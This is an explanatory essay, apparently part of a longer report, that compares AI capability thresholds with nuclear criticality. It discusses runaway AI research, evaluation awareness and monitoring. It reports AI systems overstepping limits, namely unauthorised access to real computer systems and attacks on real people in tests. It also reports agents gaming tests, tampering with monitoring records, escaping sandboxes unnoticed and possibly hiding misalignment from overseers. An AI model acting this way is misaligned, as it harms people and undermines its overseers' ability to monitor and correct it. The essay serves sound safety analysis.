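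Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, the essential tasks that people still do come to limit the whole process, even if AI labour gets cheaper. The point estimate for this second return is 3.45, but its interval also extends below 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on how the ranges were chosen. It supports the weaker conclusion that we cannot tell from present data which side of the threshold we are on.

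### Whether computing power would become the bottleneck

The most serious objection to the idea of a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as thought. According to one estimate, experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

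*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill, shows how much a computing bottleneck could matter. In its estimates, computing power has about two thirds of the weight in producing research, and thinking has one third. Doubling the number of researchers on the same chips would then multiply research output by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26%. This cuts the effective r to about a third of its original value. Progress accelerates only if the effective r is above 1, so an estimate made without the bottleneck would have to exceed 3, and few do.

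Forethought replies that better software also lets experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and learn from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. This reply is strongest if lessons from small models carry over to large ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite findings that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. They add that this may be because developers were building larger models at the time and looked for methods that suited those models.

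*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research, and its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, thinking readily replaces computing power, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. In the second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, extra thinking is nearly useless without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

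Training time also limits how fast AI capability can grow, because a leading model can take months to train. Forethought points out that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make each run a third as long and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. Training time might therefore only delay an intelligence explosion, but it would give people far longer to react than anyone has near a supercritical vessel.

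### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

The estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research. In 2026 it did only part of it, although its share was growing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic produced such figures by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders cannot check them because the company published only the totals.

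AI's share of the work also doesn't directly measure the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. In a report that August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

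Other measures point the same way, though none measures the speed of research as a whole. One internal experiment tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in fifteen months, AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark to reproducing nearly all of them. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at the company. We would expect this from Tadepalli's second condition.

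Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

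Both statements could be true, although they sound contradictory. At k = 0.5, a neutron source produces half the neutrons in a system and the chain reaction produces the other half. The chain reaction is then a major factor even though the system is far below criticality. Similarly, AI could contribute a lot to each new model without making progress accelerate by itself. Something may also have changed in that month, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

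Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its effective training compute grows 2.7-fold. If software improves in step with research effort, as they assume, progress sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. In one survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. That works out at 9% a point, or about 60% of the 15% threshold.

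Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. They also think the benefit per point is rising, so an average over the whole period could understate the latest gains. On this evidence, AI research was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but the estimate is too rough to show how long that would last.

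### Thresholds that need no chain reaction

Much of the concern about AI thresholds is about abilities unrelated to self-improvement. For example, an AI system might become able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon without being any help in AI research. Suppose the work has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the system's help gives a 50% chance of success at each step, the whole attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 times. At 90% a step, it succeeds about one time in three. Each step becomes less than twice as likely to succeed, but the whole attempt becomes more than 300 times as likely to succeed. AI could therefore cross a threshold of this kind while r stayed well below 1.

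The ability to resist correction is another example. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks do not try to push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI system with goals of its own might work around an obstacle. Unlike the threshold for k, which is always 1, the threshold for this ability would depend on the people in charge as well as on the AI. It would rise if they improved their monitoring and fall if they gave the system more access.

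People also dispute whether individual abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. In reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get a ten-digit answer completely right only about 0.1% of the time, but one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will do so about 35% of the time. With partial credit, the jumps mostly became smooth curves.

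This explains many of the jumps, but it is not always reassuring. The same arithmetic applies to the ten-step weapon, where the all-or-nothing score measures what matters because an unfinished weapon harms nobody. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also found tasks on which models did no better than chance, even with smoother scoring, until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level.

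Broad measures of AI capability have changed more steadily. Cunningham and colleagues report a nearly straight-line relation between the Epoch index and the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. The research group METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. According to Tadepalli, this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 on. Growth accelerated without a jump, but an average over many tasks can hide an abrupt change in one of them, and that one might be a dangerous ability.

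Such changes may sometimes be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do. The ability then appeared at a smaller scale than usual, which let the researchers predict, in some cases, when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This is the closest thing in AI to counting neutrons below the threshold, but it works for one known task at a time and predicts only a short way ahead.

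### The case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known argument against a sudden takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Developers have strong reasons to use the mediocre one straight away, so research will speed up gradually. Progress also shouldn't jump when AI takes over the research completely, because people will be contributing very little by then.

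The record up to 2026 fits this argument well. AI moved from completing lines of code to leading a quarter of one company's research, and nobody found a point at which progress took off. The argument is weakest at the final stage. If people's work remains essential until the end, automating 90% of the work makes research up to 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it up to 100 times as fast. The last few percent would then speed up research more than everything before them. Christiano's view requires people to become steadily less essential, and whether they do is an empirical question.

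Christiano defined a gradual takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Such a takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. People would get some warning, but they would have to act on it within a few years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Companies also have to be cautious where mistakes can kill, and they can learn some things only from real-world use. Self-driving cars took many years to improve partly because developers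 could not safely gather experience any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow explosively, and they distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it.

This argument is strong for the wider economy but applies less well inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools in weeks and rearrange its research without anyone's permission. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this difference by separating narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from broad ones that most industries could use. The narrow ones could accelerate while the economy barely changed. The researchers also expect temporary spurts. A program running at half its possible speed, for example, can only double in speed before it stops improving. If AI can improve only one of two processes that cost the same, making that process free only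 halves the total cost.

Gradual growth in AI capability could still cause a sudden increase in danger, as the slow build-up of uranium did in several plants. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect the underlying quantities to change gradually, but people would still have to measure the right ones.

### No agreed counterpart to k

Physicists can define the neutron multiplication factor k exactly, calculate it and measure it from below the threshold, and they know what happens when it passes 1. The chain-reaction analogy is weakest here, because AI capability has no measure that is understood as well.

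None of this is true of r. It depends on what counts as a doubling of software, which is fairly clear when a program does the same task with half the computing power, but not when it learns to do something new. Forethought handles new abilities by asking how much extra efficiency would have been equally useful, which is a matter of judgement. Researchers estimate r from averages over several years, so their estimates describe the past and may no longer apply. They also could not detect a small crossing of r = 1 as it happened. At r = 0.98 each doubling takes about 1.4% longer than the last, and at 1.02 about 1.3% less time, a difference far too small to detect in the available data. Nobody has observed a software explosion, so the claim that one begins at r = 1 is an untested result from a model.

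For other kinds of danger, there isn't even a candidate as good as r. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI catastrophe as the moment when some quantity passes a critical value. The mathematics works for any quantity, and Perrier doesn't settle on one, but suggests computing power, data, and how independently a system acts, among others.

The share of AI research that people still lead is a poor substitute for the falling line of 1/M in a critical experiment. At Anthropic the share fell from over 99% in February 2026 to 74% in August, and a straight line through those two points would reach zero in early 2028, but there is no theoretical reason to expect a straight line. Even a share of zero would not necessarily mean that AI capability had passed a critical point, because what happened next would depend on r and on the supply of chips.

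Better data could narrow the range for r. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model's conditions for an explosion hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computing power they use to train new models, and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, to find out which one limits their progress.

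## What the safe operation of present AI systems shows about more capable ones

AI developers have no measurable counterpart to k, so they and their critics judge future systems partly by how present ones have behaved. They disagree about how much that behavior can show. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that systems too weak to defeat their overseers cannot show how stronger ones will behave. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to learn from AI's failures in use while they are still small, and some AI companies defend gradual release on similar grounds. The companies' safety policies also assume that tests can detect a dangerous ability before it does harm, provided the limit leaves some margin.

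We can test each of these views against the nuclear record, but only by analogy. The record can show that a way of reasoning from experience has worked or failed before, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Low risk because capabilities are limited

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that AI systems act on aims their developers did not intend. Two of the claims supporting the rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The company lists one limitation as the possibility that abilities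 and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The research group METR reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

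This is the closest AI comes to the safety of a subcritical vessel. A vessel with too little uranium to go critical in any shape is safe however carelessly people run the plant, so years without an accident are little evidence of how well they run it. If METR is right, Anthropic's record up to July 2026 is similar. It is good evidence that models of that ability, used in that way, did not cause a catastrophe, but weak evidence that the safeguards would have stopped a model able to cause one.

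Before the Tokaimura accident, workers at JCO had unknowingly relied on the shape of the column to prevent criticality, and then they stopped using it. METR has at least identified the protection that matters most at present, which is the models' limited capability. But AI companies are trying to remove this protection by making each new model more capable, so safety will have to depend more on safeguards and alignment training.

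METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about the earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because their capabilities were limited. Both reviews could be right about the models they covered and still provide little evidence about the next ones.

Anthropic's claim about earlier models deserves some weight because successive models probably have a lot in common, but how much depends on whether they share the relevant features. The plant at Electrostal worked with weakly enriched uranium for more than a year, then had an accident 12 days after switching to more highly enriched uranium, although most of the equipment and staff presumably stayed the same.

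### Yudkowsky and Soares: one decisive test

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before AI systems can overpower humanity from the time after. Engineers can watch a system fail, correct it and try again in the first period, but in the second a system with the wrong aims could prevent them from correcting it. They therefore have to develop their safety methods on systems that can't overpower humanity, and those methods must work the first time on a system that can.

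Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to expect a more capable system to behave differently. Training rewards what a system does, and the aims behind that behavior may only resemble the ones the developers wanted. The difference may not matter until the system has more options. They compare this to the human taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to energy-rich food. Much later, people learned enough chemistry to make sweeteners with almost no energy.

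Fermi's team could use measurements from below the threshold to predict when Chicago Pile-1 would become critical, because they understood the physics on both sides of it. So the strictest version of this argument, that experience below a threshold shows nothing about what happens above it, is false for uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that nobody understands AI that well, which is true so far. The nuclear evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that experience with weak systems can't show how strong ones will behave unless we understand how the two are related.

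Unlike a mass of uranium, an AI system might also have a reason to hide how dangerous it is. If it understood its situation, it might behave well while people could still correct it, whatever its aims were. A trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one would then have the same good record, so the record could not help us tell them apart.

Even if developers make each model only slightly more capable than the last, one of those small steps can cross a threshold. Experience with the previous model should be a good guide to behavior that changes gradually, but not to whether the next step crosses a threshold. The last batch at Windscale probably added very little to the plutonium already in the vessel. A slightly more capable AI system might likewise be the first that would succeed if it tried to escape human control.

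A larger difference between the two cases is how bad the first accident would be. Criticality accidents killed only people close by, so the nuclear industry could learn from them, and it did, though sometimes slowly. If the first serious AI failure were permanent, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, developers could not become safer after a few bad years, as the nuclear industry did.

Their conclusion depends heavily on that expectation. If a badly misaligned system would more often cause a large but recoverable disaster first, people could still learn something from experience before it was too late. The nuclear record can't show whether this is so, because no criticality accident could have ended everyone's chance to learn from it.

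### Learning from failures in use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe failures that appeared in ordinary use but not in testing. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing the tool had used information from after the diagnosis. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot also went badly wrong in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long.

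Self-driving cars are their main example of how this learning can work safely. Over more than two decades, developers repeatedly tested the cars in somewhat more realistic conditions and used the new data to improve them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made a related argument for releasing successively more powerful general AI systems, so that the company and society could learn and adjust at each stage.

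This resembles the stepwise approach in critical experiments, except that the experimenters were watching a quantity that moved steadily towards a known danger point. A car's crashes and near crashes are a fairly good guide to the risk of more crashes, but they would not be to kinds of harm that only a much more capable system could cause.

Many AI failures are already on record. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. To work out a failure rate, we would also need to know how many tasks the agents did and how many failures nobody found or published.

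Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems, all during tests of hacking ability. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as serious. Anyone counting incidents in July would have found only three, although the fourth had already happened.

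Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a very different rate. AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

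That is about one run in five, compared with about one transcript in 47,000 in Anthropic's first search. The two figures differ in the models, the tasks and what counted as an incident, so we can't treat the gap as a difference in danger. But it shows that AISI could have learned little about its own test from an overall average. Relying on one would have been a mistake like Mayak's in 1962, when it applied an average from ordinary plutonium residue to residue from a new process.

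### Whether small failures predict large ones

Small failures in nuclear plants were useful warnings when they shared a cause with the accident that followed, as with the deposit workers found at Novosibirsk in 1996. By contrast, a minor leak in a pipe would not have shown that a stirrer could make a tank at Los Alamos go critical.

The AISI incident may share a cause with more serious failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, an attack on people through software they rely on. They recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results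 in models from other companies.

A tendency to find bad reasons for continuing a task could matter much more in a more capable system. This incident is therefore some evidence about the training methods, though it provides little evidence about whether such a system could escape human control.

The AISI researchers could rerun the same test to see how often the behavior appeared, and could compare other models under the same conditions. Nuclear investigators could sometimes build a copy of the vessel, as they did after Windscale, but they could not rerun the shift with the same operators. In this respect, AI incidents are easier to learn from.

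Companies have also acted on the incidents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, to improve safety. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because people changed their practices before a catastrophe occurred.

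A drop in visible failures can mislead, as a shorter list of software faults can, because the faults that remain are usually harder to find. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's incident investigations, points out that a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on alignment tests. Recorded failures would then fall even if the underlying problem remained.

Failures of the safeguards can be more informative than harm, as they were at the Erwin and Columbia fuel plants. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The number of biological attacks would probably have stayed at zero with or without the filters, particularly if few of the contractors wanted to build such a weapon. The gap is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were, but it does show that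 one protection could be missing for eleven months.

OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of work inside the company, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. These attempts were still visible in the agents' written reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with that reasoning. The failures were small, but they deserve more attention than most mistakes of similar size because they affected how people would notice larger ones.

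### Limits set below the danger

An alternative to waiting for failures is to set limits on what an AI system can do before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out an early version of this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Ideally, they wanted companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size. But they thought estimates of such risks were too unreliable to base decisions on, so they recommended using the acceptable risk to help set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

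The approach needs a margin because developers test models only at intervals and may underestimate what they can do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective training compute and aimed for a buffer of about sixfold before the dangerous level, so that a model should not become dangerous between two tests.

Process plants work in much the same way, and the method has a good record where people apply it. The scrubber at Columbia in 2016 held three times its uranium limit without going critical. Specialists had set the limit well below the dangerous amount, using measurements of how much uranium can go critical in different conditions. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI. If a company sets its limit at a sixth of the level it believes is dangerous, but that estimate is ten times too high, the limit will still be above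 the level that is actually dangerous.

The margin also has to last long enough for people to act. Suppose a company decides that an AI system would be dangerous if it could complete tasks of a certain length, and sets its warning level at a quarter of that length. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has recently doubled every 131 days. At that rate, two doublings would use up the margin in just under nine months. If progress became twice as fast, it would last just over four months, which could be less time than it takes to build a good safeguard.

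Progress became faster in 2026, at least at one company. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that METR had found the company's models improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to the use of AI in research, and White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed.

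METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of these warning levels, Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

If the models crossed the threshold while the risk was still low, that is encouraging, because it means the threshold left some margin, as a warning level should. But a margin protects people only if they can tell that they have started to use it up before it is gone. METR published its review in November, nearly four months after the date it covered, and could say only that a crossing was plausible. The company at Columbia was also slow to report that it had exceeded its limit.

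They also have to stop, or do something just as effective. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports.

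There can be good reasons to change a threshold, especially when the first version was a guess. But people are most tempted to use that flexibility when keeping to a limit would mean giving something up. Flexibility had the same weakness at Los Alamos in 1958, when the laboratory kept using its large tanks because the procedures had worked so far.

### AI tests as neutron counters

Capability thresholds would work much better if tests of AI were as dependable as neutron counts. A neutron counter near a vessel affects the uranium only by reflecting a few extra neutrons back into it. In a careful experiment, the counter detects the same fraction of the neutrons each time, so a change in the count indicates a change in the uranium.

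Tests of AI ability can already be too easy to set an upper limit on what a model can do. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find such a limit quickly, but the model did too well. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with the existing trend. Reasoning from the trend is sensible, but it would be least reliable if ability had jumped, when an upper limit would matter most.

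Tests of how a system tends to behave have a deeper problem, because the system may respond to the test itself. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This does not show that it believed it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently as a result. But if a system did behave differently, the test would lose most of its value as evidence.

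Suppose an untrustworthy system would do something seriously wrong in 5% of realistic tasks, and a trustworthy one never would. If the untrustworthy system can't recognise a test, its chance of passing 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The trustworthy system would then be about 170 times as likely to get a perfect result. Now suppose the untrustworthy system recognises 96 of the 100 tests and behaves well in those 96. Its chance of a perfect result is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the trustworthy system is only about 1.2 times as likely to get one. This is a bad case, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this.

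There is some early evidence that telling a model about a test can change what it does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task on which they often cheated, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behavior:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
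| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated a little over half as often as Fable 5.1 without the line about the benchmark, and about an eighth as often with it. The newer model looks better either way, but much of its apparent improvement with the line came from its response to being told about the benchmark. This is like a neutron counter catching a smaller fraction of the neutrons. Fable 5.1 behaved worse, but testing it gave a more reliable guide to its behavior elsewhere. The post calls the work very tentative, and the table covers only one task.

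A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested than it would in real use. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had concluded they were simulated. A model that reached the same conclusion in a properly isolated test might do harm there that it would avoid if it knew the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5 had poor reasons for believing the people were simulated.

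So developers need to know both how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior and in which direction. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published little on either. The company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found evidence in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. These figures don't show whether the choices became safer or more harmful. Running the same tests with and without clear signs that they are tests, as peralice did, would help answer this.

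Monitoring a system during real work avoids part of the problem, and in that way it is closer to leaving a neutron counter beside a vessel. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI system reads the actions and written reasoning of another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

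One such property is that AI systems need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models that AISI had tested earlier could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, a monitor that reads that reasoning will miss more.

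AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring still works for many dangerous acts, but if these trends continue, an absence of alarms will be weaker evidence of safety with each new generation of models.

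### What safety engineers would ask for

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear equipment build an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They do not usually rely on one measurement or on a safe record. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares this practice with the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as outsiders to AI, but have worked on critical software for decades.

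They say that no modern aircraft accident has happened because engineers failed to check that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers wrote requirements that did not cover every hazard. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. As in the nuclear plants, the specialists' calculations were usually right, but the analysis had left something out.

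This is a serious problem for AI companies, because general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can list all the hazards. Anthropic claims in its August report that its threat modelling (the analysis of how harm could come about) is sufficient. If the analysis omitted an important route to disaster, good evidence about the other routes would not make up for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers can sometimes keep a system safe with less understanding of its interior. A nuclear reactor's protection system keeps a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, within known safe limits. A fairly simple device outside the reactor can enforce those limits, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Favourable geometry protects a process plant in a similar way.

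Nobody has found limits of this kind that would make an AI system safe for every use. Bloomfield and Rushby examined the frameworks and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behavior. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself to reduce risk, and Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They prefer a separate guard that engineers can assure to a high standard.

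The criticism is partly out of date. Anthropic's 2026 report sets out its case as a series of claims, and describes sandboxes, monitoring and filters that can block some actions. But where one AI system monitors another, the monitor is also a learned system that nobody fully understands. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

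Cotra thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and she finds it hard to put a confident limit on it even a few months ahead. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge their conclusions. White accepted in the letter that Anthropic's redactions make METR's report on its research hard for others to verify, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.
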